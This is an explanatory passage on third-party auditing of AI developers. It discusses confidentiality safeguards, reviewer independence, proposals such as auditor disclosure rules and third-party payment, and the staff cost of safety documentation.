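Outside reviewers could leak a developer's confidential information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies already manage this risk in financial audits and mergers by making reviewers read documents in monitored rooms and logging which files they open. Newer software can let evaluators test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small models that weren't in commercial use.

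The objection about independence is harder to answer, because developers decide which reviewers get access and may also pay them. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers 0% on whether they commit not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Some reviewers set their own conditions, but these can't oblige a developer to give them access. SecureBio, for example, follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum and has published its own reports, separate from the developers', on models it tested before release.

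Brundage's group proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. At level 3 and above, someone other than the developer would pay the auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about what it was hiding, as financial auditors sometimes do. This would give companies a strong incentive to grant access, but only if a customer, an insurer or a regulator acted on the auditor's report. In Europe and California, the law can provide some of that incentive.

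Filling in forms takes staff time away from testing models, and a company under pressure to release may come to treat a complete form as proof of safety. The time required depends on what reviewers ask for. A one-page record might take two hours, far less than a full assessment, but a full safety case for every model would take much longer and might well displace useful work. Developers could reserve safety cases for models that come close to a threshold, as Heron Mini did in hacking.
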